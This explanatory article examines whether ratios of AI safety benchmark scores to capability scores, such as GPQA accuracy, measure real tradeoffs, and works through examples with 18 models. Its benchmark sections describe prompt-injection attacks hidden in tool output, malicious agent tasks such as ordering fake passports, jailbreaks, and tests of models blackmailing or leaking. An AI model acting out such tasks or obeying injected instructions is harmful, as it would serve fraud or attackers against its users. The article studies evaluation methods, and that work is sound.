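# Do ratios of safety to capability scores measure tradeoffs?

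## Safety scores, capability scores and the ratios built from them

A safety-to-capability ratio compares an AI model's score on a safety test with its score on a capability test. Some evaluators divide the safety score by the capability score. Others compare two versions of a model, dividing the gain in capability by the loss of safety. They may read the result as a tradeoff, meaning how much safety a developer must give up for each extra unit of capability with the available means held fixed, or as a sign that capability brings disproportionate risk. Whether either reading is sound depends first on where the two scores come from.

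The models here are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write code. Developers can connect them to tools such as a web browser or an email account. A model that uses such tools to work through a task is called an agent.

### How a safety score arises

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and traces the form to computer science, where researchers reuse one test set so that results stay comparable and the highest score marks the state of the art. A safety benchmark also requires a judgement about what counts as harm. In the paper's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on coherence and knowledge, yet a safety test may rank it lower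 because GPT-5 could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Part of a weak model's safety therefore comes from its lack of capability.

The simplest safety score is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Another is the share of answers that a judge, usually another language model, does not consider harmful. The two can differ because a reply that explains why a request is dangerous and gives no usable instructions is harmless but may not count as a refusal. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to models given extra training for a particular task and found that the measures did not agree. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one small model answered safety questions with single letters, and the automated judge flagged many of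 those letters as unsafe. The model's safety score fell because it had lost the ability to reply sensibly.

A safety score depends on the prompts and the scorer as much as on the model. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effects of prompts and scorer by collecting answers from 13 open models and grading the same answers with the scorers of five benchmarks. ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, which treats nearly any answer as a failure, rated about 97% of the answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe. JailbreakBench's scorer, which checks for specific harmful detail, rated about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. These rates correspond to safety scores of 0.03 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfectly safe.

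Other safety scores measure how well a model resists attacks. In InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents, the attack is an instruction hidden in material that a tool returns to the model, and the safety score is one minus the share of attacks that succeed. This score still requires a choice about how to count outputs that make no sense. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 300 InjecAgent items on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and got usable outputs on only 116. The model resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116 items. Counting every unusable output as a successful attack lowers the score to 12%, while counting every one as safe raises it to 74%.

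*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which supplies the safety scores for the worked examples below, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and reworded versions bring the total to 440. The tools are simulated, so the agent's actions have no real-world effects. One task is to find a maker of fake passports on the dark web and order a passport by email. The grading code checks whether the agent used all the necessary tools, used them in the right order, emailed the right address and asked for the right document. An agent that meets two of these four criteria scores 0.5 on the task. The harm score is the average over tasks, and the safety score is one minus the harm score.

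AgentHarm also records how often the agent refuses, but Wang and colleagues did not use this separate figure in their safety score. They point out that an agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that, within a model family, more capable models score higher for harm when they do not refuse. Incompetence therefore raises the safety score here, whereas it lowered the score in the single-letter case, so an evaluator who hopes to correct a safety score for capability needs to know the direction of the error.

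### How a capability score arises

Capability scores are easier to explain, since most test questions have a right answer. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions written so that a web search is little help. In a sample question from Inspect's *GPQA*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, the model gets the lifetimes of two quantum states and must choose which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. With four options, random guessing scores about 25%. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates score 65% on the hardest 198 questions, the "Diamond" set, and skilled people from outside the field score 34% even with web access.

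A composite index combines several such tests into one score. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their makers, combines ten evaluations covering mathematics, science, coding and reasoning in version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index. The score therefore depends on which tests are included and how much weight each receives.

Ratings from paired comparisons need no answer key. A judge sees two models' answers to the same task, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, turns many such wins and losses into a rating for each model. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of how readily models resort to dangerous conduct, measures capability with Elo scores from LMArena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous answers. It compares these with a safety score, defined as 100 minus the model's propensity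 score. A capability score can therefore be a percentage, a blend of percentages or a four-digit rating.

### Eighteen models for worked examples

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published a table of 18 models in an audit of whether one agent-safety benchmark can substitute for another. The table lists AgentHarm safety and GPQA accuracy side by side, so it is convenient for trying out ratios. These six rows include the highest and lowest values in both columns.

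| Model | AgentHarm safety | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 30.4 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.81 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.78 | 46.7 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.35 | 28.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.24 | 44.0 |

The safety figures come from the auditors' own runs of 44 AgentHarm tasks, while the GPQA figures are those the models' providers reported. Reported GPQA scores seem fairly reliable. Epoch AI, a research group, compared them with its own runs for eight leading models, one per developer, and found no significant difference for any; the widest gap was 2.8 percentage points. The least reliable GPQA figure in the table is probably the 44.0% for Mistral-Large. Mistral published no GPQA result for the model's July 2024 release, according to Epoch AI, which used a third party's 48.6% instead. The 44.0% may come from another release or another way of running the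 test.

All 18 models date from 2024 and 2025 and are old by now. The best of them on GPQA, OpenAI's o3-mini, scores 77.2%, while Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The table is used here to illustrate the arithmetic and is no guide to which model to use today. Wang and colleagues did not divide one column by the other, so every ratio based on their table, here and in later sections, is a new calculation.

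### Level ratios and change ratios

Three letters keep the arithmetic short. S is the safety score, a benchmark result on which higher means safer, here between 0 and 1. C is the capability score, on which higher means better at tasks; for the table it is GPQA accuracy as a decimal, so that 30.4% becomes 0.304. R is the risk score, defined as

R = 1 − S.

The "risk score" R is the rate of unsafe behaviour on one test. Engineers usually use "risk" to mean both how likely a harm is and how severe it is, so the name overstates what R measures. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures, which leaves out severity. They add that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm people suffer. Likewise, an R of 0.11 need not mean half as much harm as an R of 0.22.

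A level ratio divides one score by another for a single model. The two common forms are S/C, safety per unit of capability, and C/R, capability per unit of risk. For o3-mini they come to

S/C = 0.77 / 0.772 ≈ 1.00 and C/R = 0.772 / 0.23 ≈ 3.36.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two ratios are 2.93 and 2.76. Both ratios use the same two test results, but this small model is almost three times as good as o3-mini by the first and clearly worse by the second.

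A change ratio compares two versions of a model, dividing the change in one score by the change in the other:

change ratio = (C₂ − C₁) / (S₁ − S₂),

where the subscripts mark the earlier and the later version. It gives the capability gained for each unit of safety lost. The table has no successive versions of one model, but two sizes of Llama-3.1 can stand in for them. From the 8B to the 70B model, C rises by 0.163 and S falls by 0.11, so the change ratio is about 1.48. From Mistral-Nemo to the larger Mistral-Large, C rises by 0.160 and S again falls by 0.11, which gives about 1.45. The two results are nearly equal, yet the Mistral models complete far more of the harmful tasks than the Llama models do. A change ratio carries no information about the level from which the change began.

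### Why evaluators want a single number

The best argument for dividing safety by capability is that it seems to correct safety for capability, but S/C does the opposite for Llama-3.1-8B. This model has the highest AgentHarm safety of all 18 models, at 0.89, but answers GPQA questions only a little better than chance. It is unclear how much of its safety score reflects good conduct and how much reflects inability. A correction should discount the part due to inability, but dividing by the model's low capability score raises its already high safety score further.

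A single score also lets readers rank models, which is often impossible with two scores. Claude-3-Haiku is safer than o3-mini on AgentHarm but scores far lower on GPQA, so the two scores alone don't determine which model is better overall. Any ratio would rank them, but only by assuming an exchange rate between safety and capability that its author may not have chosen deliberately.

A single number is also easy to report. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), a study of twelve models, offers a composite safety score "For readers who want one number", but warns that it is only descriptive, since two of its four components correlate at 0.996 and so practically count the same thing twice. Readers tend to miss such warnings. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people about a dashboard that grades models from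 F− to A+. Twenty were confident that they understood what the score represented, but only 10 were confident that they understood what it did not represent. The gap is wide, although the sample is small and the answers record only how well people thought they understood.

Several recent measures are variants of the plain ratio. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tracks a model through rounds of self-improvement with a "Capability Alignment Ratio", meant to express the capability gained per unit of drift from the model's original behaviour. The dashboard of Emmerson and colleagues multiplies safety by inverse capability (100 minus a capability index), each raised to a user-set weight, so a more capable model gets a lower grade for the same conduct.

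Some scores divide a mean by its spread, as the Sharpe ratio does in finance. The Sharpe ratio is an investment's average return above a riskless rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. *Toward the Evaluation of Large Language Models Considering Score Variance* (Sakai, Nohejl and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's mean score by one plus its spread across differently worded prompts. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) ranks models by the Sharpe ratio of bets based on their forecasts. Neither paper includes a safety score, but both are relevant because people who divide capability by risk often have the Sharpe ratio in mind, and the resemblance between the two ratios needs checking.

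A ratio of safety to capability scores can be checked in order, starting with what it is meant to measure, because S/C, C/R and a change ratio measure different things. The second check is whether "twice as much" means something for both scores, since division makes sense only if it does. If ratios are compared across many models, the next check is whether a correlation among them is real or comes from the division itself. The claim that risk grows faster than capability needs a separate test of proportionality. The error margin also needs checking, because it can become very wide when the denominator is small. Finance has used risk-adjusted ratios for decades, and its experience shows when dividing by risk works and how it goes wrong. The last check is whether a method that keeps the two scores separate would be more useful for the question at hand.

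## Deciding what question the ratio is meant to answer

People who combine a safety score and a capability score in a ratio usually want to answer one of four questions. A buyer may ask which model is safer for its level of capability, or which gives more capability per unit of risk. A developer about to add a safeguard wants to know how much capability the model will lose. A regulator may want to know whether risk is growing faster than capability from one generation of models to the next. Each question suggests a different formula.

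| Question | Expression it suggests |
|---|---|
| Which model is safer for its ability? | S/C |
| Which model gives more ability per unit of risk? | C/R |
| What does a safety measure cost? | (C before − C after) / (S after − S before) |
| Does risk outrun capability as models improve? | % change in R / % change in C |

The regulator's expression is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for a one percent change in another. The buyer's two expressions are level ratios and need only one set of scores per model, which is probably why they are popular.

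### S/C rises when capability falls

Most familiar ratios divide something people want by something they want less of, such as kilometres by litres of fuel or investment return by risk. C/R follows this pattern, but S/C divides one thing people want by another. A model can therefore raise its S/C by becoming safer or by becoming worse at science. If o3-mini kept its safety score of 0.77 and lost half its GPQA accuracy, its S/C would double.

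Among the 18 models, the effect is large enough for S/C to rank a plainly worse model above a better one. Mistral-Nemo gets 0.35/0.280 = 1.25 and o3-mini gets 0.77/0.772 ≈ 1.00, although o3-mini is much safer and much more capable. Mistral-Nemo is a dominated model, meaning that another model equals or beats it on both scores and beats it on at least one. C/R ranks the two correctly, giving Mistral-Nemo 0.43 and o3-mini 3.36. o3-mini beats 14 of the other 17 models on both scores, but S/C ranks five of those 14 above it, including Mistral-Nemo.

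A more capable model can do more damage, so perhaps it should have to show more safety. But S/C is not a usable standard for judging whether a model's safety has kept pace with its capability, because a model with perfect scores on both tests would get 1/1 = 1.00, which is lower than Mistral-Nemo's ratio.

If one model is at least as good as another on both C and R, C/R can't rank it lower, because its numerator is at least as large and its denominator is no larger. But such pairs can be ranked without a ratio. For a pair such as Claude-3-Haiku and o3-mini, where each model is better on one score, C/R counts halving R exactly the same as doubling C, and neither a hospital nor a games studio has any particular reason to weigh the two that way.

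### Measuring safety among the tasks a model can do

Dividing a safety score by a science score still gives a model credit for not causing harm that it was too weak to cause. Several benchmarks remove that credit by checking, for each item, whether the model was able to act at all.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, sorts each safety-critical moment into a safe action, an unsafe action or no useful action. Suppose an agent acts safely in 20 moments out of 100, acts unsafely in 10 and does nothing useful in the other 70. If the score counts only harm, as the share of moments without an unsafe action, the agent gets 0.90. Its conditional safety, which is safe actions divided by all safe and unsafe actions, is 20/30, or 0.67.

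*SafeArena* (2025), a test for agents that use websites, pairs each harmful task with a safe counterpart. Its normalized safety score is the share of pairs in which the agent did not complete the harmful task, counting only pairs whose safe task it completed. An agent that completes 40 safe tasks and 10 of their harmful counterparts scores 0.75. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) applies a stricter rule to coding agents. It runs each task in its 212 pairs four times and counts a risky task only if the agent succeeds at the harmless counterpart in all four runs.

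These scores are also fractions, but the numerator counts a subset of the cases in the denominator, so the result is a proportion between 0 and 1. However, each agent is scored on its own selection of tasks. A weak agent may be scored on only a few easy ones, and conditional safety is undefined for an agent that never does anything useful.

### Equal ratios at very different levels

A model with S = 0.9 and C = 0.9 has the same S/C as a model with S = 0.1 and C = 0.1. On a graph with capability on the x-axis and safety on the y-axis, all models with the same S/C lie on one straight line through the origin. The ratio is the slope of that line, so it doesn't show how far along the line a model is.

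Among the 18 models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Nemo have nearly equal ratios, 1.22 and 1.25, but their safety scores are 0.60 and 0.35. C/R also doesn't show how high the scores are. It equals 3 for a model with C = 0.9 and R = 0.3, and for one with C = 0.3 and R = 0.1. A company that refuses to deploy any model with R above 0.2 could use only the second model, and would need the original scores to identify it.

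### Average and marginal rates

Economists distinguish an average rate, which divides one total by another, from a marginal rate, which divides a small change in one by the change in the other. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI lab that splits its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In one version, the pace of capability research grows with the square root of the computing power it gets. At 100 units of computing power the pace is 10, an average of 0.10 per unit, but the 101st unit adds only about 0.05. A lab that used the average to decide where to put its next unit would overestimate what that unit adds to capability research by a factor of about two.

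A level ratio is an average of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B has an S/C of 2.93 and Llama-3.1-70B has 1.67, so both seem to have plenty of safety per unit of capability. But from the 8B model to the 70B model, safety falls by 0.67 for each unit of capability gained, and only this marginal rate has the form of a tradeoff.

A tradeoff also requires fixed resources and methods, and these differ between developers. Mistral and OpenAI built Mistral-Nemo and o3-mini separately, with their own data, budgets and training methods. Neither company could have turned one model into the other by giving up some safety or capability, so the two level ratios don't describe a choice that either developer faced. A buyer, however, does choose between finished models. Moving from Claude-3-Haiku to o3-mini lowers AgentHarm safety by 0.04 and raises GPQA accuracy by 43.9 points. The two models' level ratios, 2.43 and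 1.00, don't show either difference.

A study of chatbots that play fictional characters shows how easily a tradeoff can appear in such data. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Darkness*, scored nine models from several developers on safety and on utility, here meaning skill at role-play. They then turned each model's two average scores, Ŝ and Û, into shares:

P_S = e^Ŝ / (e^Ŝ + e^Û) and P_U = e^Û / (e^Ŝ + e^Û).

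The safety and utility shares always add up to one, so a larger safety share means a smaller utility share, even if the safest models are also the best at role-play. The researchers read the shares as "a significant trade-off between safety and utility across all models", but the shares can't show that.

Their next experiment is much better evidence. They trained one model, LLaMA-3-8B, on sets of dialogues in which villains supplied from none to half of the material. As that share rose, the safety scores for bias and offensiveness fell steadily, while the model got better at the characters' knowledge and style. The experiment varied one thing and measured both scores, so the result is a true tradeoff, at least for this way of training a model to play villains.

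Comparing only models from the same developer is a compromise. Wang and colleagues looked at six organisations with at least four models each and found no consistent relationship between capability and safety, with a positive correlation in some organisations and a negative one in others. The average correlation was −0.14 for a test of blackmail and leaking, and +0.26 for a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

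*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark on how models apply human rights to people's lives, has more recent examples. From Claude-Sonnet-4.6 to Claude-Opus-4.8, capability rises by 0.71 and the harm score, on which higher means safer, falls by 0.09, so the model gains 7.9 points of capability for each point of safety lost. From Gemini-3-Flash to Gemini-3.1-Pro, capability rises by 0.61 and safety rises by 0.11. The same formula gives −5.5, where the minus sign means that no safety was lost. From Gemini-3-Flash to Gemini-3.5-Flash it gives −11.6, which looks twice as good mostly because safety rose less (by 0.05). A change ratio measures a tradeoff only when one score goes up and the other goes down.

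### What one safety measure cost

Comparing a model before and after a single intervention removes most of these difficulties. Researchers call the loss of general ability from safety training the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on general tests before the training minus its score afterwards. This formula leaves out how much safety the training added. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures the tax as the probability that a judge finds the untreated model's answer more helpful than the treated model's. If ties are impossible, an intervention that doesn't affect helpfulness scores 0.5, so the natural baseline is 0.5 rather than zero.

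The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and includes the claim that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". However, whether a particular safety measure reduces performance has to be tested, and the result may differ from one ability to another.

*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, May 2026) reports enough figures to calculate how much capability is lost for a given gain in safety. The researchers studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. For each of twenty safety principles, such as privacy or child safety, the researchers separately averaged the activations behind unsafe outputs and those behind matched safe ones. Their method, called steering, pushes the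 activations from the unsafe average towards the safe one as the model processes a prompt, but only for principles on which the activations lie closer to the unsafe side.

They ran three models with and without steering, keeping all other settings the same, on two sets of about 2,000 prompts. One set came from the sources they had used to build the method and the other from new sources. Two language models rated the severity of each output from 1 to 5, and an output counted as unsafe if its average rating on any principle was 4 or more. Accuracy is the mean score on BBH (reasoning puzzles), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge).

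| Model | Accuracy (%) | Points lost | Fewer unsafe, known sources | Fewer unsafe, new sources | Points lost per 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 74.4 → 72.7 | 1.8 | 41.9% | 39.8% | 0.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 63.0 → 54.4 | 8.6 | 30.5% | 48.0% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 55.2 → 49.6 | 5.7 | 10.8% | 18.3% | 3.9 |

The last column is a new calculation that divides the points lost by the average of the two cuts and scales the result to a 10% cut. The 7B DeepSeek model lost 1.8 points of accuracy for about 40% fewer unsafe outputs, which looks like a good tradeoff. With the same method, the smallest model lost roughly nine times as many points for the same proportional cut. The 0.4 figure therefore describes this method on the 7B model, and another method might lose less accuracy.

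The size of the capability loss also depends on which abilities matter to the user. The 7B model lost 4.0 points on BBH and 4.9 on MMLU but gained 3.6 on GSM8K, for an average loss of 1.8. For a user who doesn't need the school mathematics that GSM8K tests, the average loss is about 4.5. MiMo's MMLU accuracy fell from 29.5% to 21.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering may have damaged its ability to answer in the required form as well as its knowledge.

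It is also unclear what counts as a gain in safety. When the researchers applied the push repeatedly over the first eight words or word fragments of the 7B model's output, the unsafe rate fell further than with their usual setting. But when they read the outputs, they found that many were repetitive or off-topic, and they rejected the setting because a judge may rate gibberish as safe. The size of the reduction also depends on how unsafe outputs are counted. Adding MiMo's unsafe reasoning traces and unsafe answers on the known sources gives a reduction of 52%, compared with the published 30.5%, possibly because the researchers counted a prompt once if either part was unsafe.

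Even a careful before-and-after comparison gives only an average over the whole step from no steering to full steering. Li and colleagues varied the strength on a small set of 20 prompts. Weak steering did almost nothing, a strength of 2.0 did best, and at 2.5 part of the benefit disappeared. The average benefit per unit of steering therefore looks excellent at 2.0, even though steering a little more would reduce the benefit. To work out how much accuracy is lost for the benefit gained at each increase in strength, a developer would also need the accuracy at each strength, which this experiment did not record.

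### Altman's ratio of safety progress to capability progress

The best-known statement about such a ratio comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". He was qualifying his earlier points that discussing safety and capability separately is a false dichotomy and that OpenAI's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

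The sentence seems to have been added late, since it was not in the draft that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, commented on. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (Soares, 2023) shows the draft, the comments and the published text side by side. Soares objected that capabilities traditionally run far ahead of alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He expected everyone to die if the field kept to the current ratio of capabilities to alignment "or even a slightly better one". Altman's published sentence adopts this ratio, inverted, but leaves out the warning that a modest improvement would be too little.

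That warning is about levels, which a ratio of progress leaves out. Suppose safety and capability were measured in the same unit and started at 10 and 100. In the first year safety gains 1 and capability gains 10, and in the second year they gain 2 and 15. The ratio of progress rises from 0.10 to 0.13, as Altman wanted, but the gap between safety and capability grows from 90 to 99 and then to 112. Whether safety is sufficient at the end depends on how much safety a system of that capability needs, which the ratio doesn't measure.

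The post names no measure of either kind of progress, so nobody can test the remark as it stands. Testing it would require scores from at least three dates, because each ratio requires two dates and showing an increase requires two ratios. The safety test and scorer would have to stay the same throughout, and the test would have to leave room for improvement at the end, because a model that already scores 0.98 can gain no more than 0.02, however good the research is. The safety test would also have to distinguish good conduct from inability. Otherwise, a gain in capability could register as a loss of safety, or the reverse.

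How a lab divides its resources is easier to observe but answers a different question. In Gan's reference case, a lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and 50% for capability research, an input ratio of 0.1. Progress may not follow the same ratio, since the two kinds of research may respond differently to extra computing power. Gan also points out that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can advance capability. An evaluator would have to decide whether to count a technique that makes a model both more obedient and more useful as safety or capability research, and that decision could change the result.

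Capability progress has meanwhile sped up. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described how it uses AI to speed up its own research. If the pace of capability progress doubles, the pace of safety progress has to more than double for Altman's ratio to rise. At the same time, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of growing dangers and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. This would raise the ratio by slowing capability progress, as long as safety research slowed less.

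## Checking whether the two scores can be divided

The ratio of two temperatures depends on where the scale's zero is. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, because in Fahrenheit the same days are at 68° and 50°, a ratio of 1.36. Many capability scores have the same problem, so an evaluator who has settled what a ratio is for still has to check that the two scores can be divided.

### Scale types and the test of meaningfulness

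The psychologist S. S. Stevens, in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), sorted scales by which changes to their numbers lose no information. On a nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, the numbers only tell things apart, so people can replace them with any other distinct numbers. An ordinal scale, such as finishing places in a race, allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale has equal steps and an arbitrary zero, so people can multiply every value by a positive constant and add another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only multiplication by a positive constant, as in converting metres to feet.

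Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes turned this idea into a test in *Basic Measurement Theory* (1963). A statement about measurements is meaningful if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. "This plank is twice as long as that one" is meaningful because if it holds in metres it also holds in feet, but "Today is twice as warm as yesterday" is not, because it can be true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit.

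The same test applies to a ranking by S/C. Suppose model 1 has the higher ratio, so that S₁/C₁ > S₂/C₂. Multiplying every capability score by a positive constant divides both ratios by that constant and leaves their order alone. Adding a constant a to every capability score is different. As long as all the capability scores stay positive, model 1 keeps its lead only if

S₁C₂ − S₂C₁ > a(S₂ − S₁).

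The left side is fixed, but the right side changes with a. If one of the two models is higher on both safety and capability, some value of a reverses their order. If one model is safer and the other more capable, the safer model has the higher S/C for every value of a, because it has both the larger numerator and the smaller denominator. So when the zero of the capability scale is arbitrary, S/C is unreliable for the first kind of pair, and for the second it gives the same order as the safety scores alone.

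C/R has the opposite weakness. Moving the zero of C can reverse the ranking of two models when one is more capable and the other is less risky. Those are the pairs a buyer might want a ratio to compare.

A change ratio has weaker requirements. It needs equal steps on both scales but no true zero, because adding a constant to both capability scores doesn't change C₂ − C₁. Changing the unit multiplies every change ratio by the same factor.

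Some people dispute that the type of scale should limit the arithmetic. *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953) describes a statistician who averages shirt numbers to test whether one team was given unusually low ones. He can answer that question with averages even though shirt numbers form a nominal scale. By the same reasoning, anyone may divide 0.35 by 0.280 and report 1.25 as a fact about two test results. But the scores need a true zero if the evaluator reads 1.25 as an amount of safety per unit of capability.

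### Correcting GPQA for guessing

GPQA accuracy seems to have a true zero, since a model can get no questions right. But guessing among the four options already earns about 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its accuracy is

C = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (C − 0.25)/0.75.

Subtracting 25 points and dividing by 0.75 reduces Mistral-Nemo's accuracy of 28.0% to 4% of answers known. The division scales every model's score equally, so only the subtraction can change the ranking.

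That subtraction raises Mistral-Nemo's S/C ratio from 1.25 to 0.35/0.030 ≈ 11.7, moving it from sixth to second of the 18 models. Claude-3-Haiku's ratio rises only from 2.43 to 9.8, so it drops from second to third, even though its safety score is more than twice Mistral-Nemo's and its science score is also higher. The ranking is also very sensitive to the exact amount subtracted. The two models tie at 24.0 points, and at 26.4 points Mistral-Nemo would tie with Llama-3.1-8B for first place.

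The correction also reverses some rankings by C/R. Llama-3.1-8B has a higher ratio than Llama-3.1-70B on raw accuracy (2.76 versus 2.12), but a lower one after the subtraction (0.49 versus 0.99).

Corrected accuracy more plausibly has a true zero, but the correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that can only rule out two of the four options will be right half the time, and the formula treats it as fully knowing some of those answers. A model that scores below 25%, as MiMo did on MMLU after steering, gets a negative corrected score.

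Even a perfect correction would only find the point at which a model knows none of the answers to these questions. Such a model might still write good English and working code, and it might score well above zero on a school science test. It therefore makes sense to say that one model got twice as many GPQA answers right as another, but not that it is twice as capable.

### Capability scales in use

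Most of the other common capability scales have no natural zero at all.

| Capability scale | What zero means | Is "twice as much" meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No right answers on this test | Only for right answers on this test |
| Elo-type rating | Arbitrary | No |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Arbitrary | No |
| Item-response score | Usually the average of the models tested | No |
| Principal-component score | The average of the models tested | No |
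| Time horizon | No task, however short | Yes, for task length |

In an Elo system, the probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)),

where E_A and E_B are their ratings. Only the difference between the ratings matters, so an operator could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing a single prediction. Suppose one model has a safety score of 0.80 and a rating of 1,200, and another has 0.90 and 1,400. The first has the slightly higher S/C. If the operator adds 1,000 points to both ratings, the second does.

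Converting each rating E to 10^(E/400) solves the problem of the arbitrary zero, because the ratio of two converted ratings is the odds that one model beats the other. But the first model's S/C, which was 4% higher than the second's on the original ratings, is almost three times as high on the converted ones.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's result from its index score. In theory, a step from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a step from 140 to 150. The zero point is arbitrary, because Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. If it had chosen 30 and 50, the gap would still be 20 points, but GPT-5 would look 67% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of 15%. Epoch AI warns that absolute values of the index mean nothing on their own. It also refits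 the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even when none of its own results have changed.

Epoch AI's curves resemble those of item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version, the probability that a model passes an item is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

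where θ is the model's position on the scale, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scale has equal steps, in the sense that the same gain in θ always has the same effect on the log-odds of passing a given item, but its zero is arbitrary.

Item response theory can also place models on a safety scale. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. The three factors that explained most of the differences between models were how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. This is a problem for a ratio with a single safety score S in the numerator, because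 two models with the same average could differ on all three. For several of the benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score. The method makes safety scores much easier to estimate and interpret, but it doesn't give them the true zero that division requires.

A principal-component score combines several benchmark results into one number, using the direction in which models differ most. The average model scores zero, so scores can be negative. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), for example, gives Llama-2 7B Chat a score of −1.86. If the capability score C is negative, a higher safety score S makes S/C lower.

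Time horizons do have a true zero. The evaluator METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A two-hour horizon is therefore twice a one-hour horizon, and converting hours to minutes doesn't change any ranking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes performance in some areas as "doubling every eight months", which makes sense for a measure such as task length but would be meaningless for an Elo rating.

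S/C still works badly with time horizons, because S can't exceed 1 and the horizon has no upper limit. A perfectly safe model with a four-hour horizon gets 1.00/4 = 0.25, while a model with a safety score of 0.30 and a one-hour horizon gets 0.30. S/C falls as horizons lengthen, almost regardless of how safe the models are.

Choosing between two reasonable capability scales can also change a ratio more than any difference in safety does. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would be four doublings, making GPT-5's time horizon 16 times as long. If the two models were equally safe, GPT-5's S/C would be 13% lower using the index and 94% lower using the time horizon. A claim that risk has grown "disproportionately" to capability also depends on which scale is used.

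### Ceilings and min-max scaling

When a test has a maximum score, large gains in capability also change the score little near the top. A model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy raises its score by only about 6%, although it makes half as many mistakes. Epoch AI's curves flatten near 0% and 100%, where models of quite different ability get similar results. GPT-6 Astra already scores 96.3% on GPQA, so a successor with the same safety score would have an S/C less than 4% lower, however much more capable it was. Among models this strong, dividing by GPQA accuracy is almost the same as dividing by one. To guard against this problem, Epoch AI's single-domain indices require a model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two of the domain's benchmarks.

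Some evaluators put scores on a common range with min-max scaling, which gives the lowest model 0, the highest 1 and the others

(C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min).

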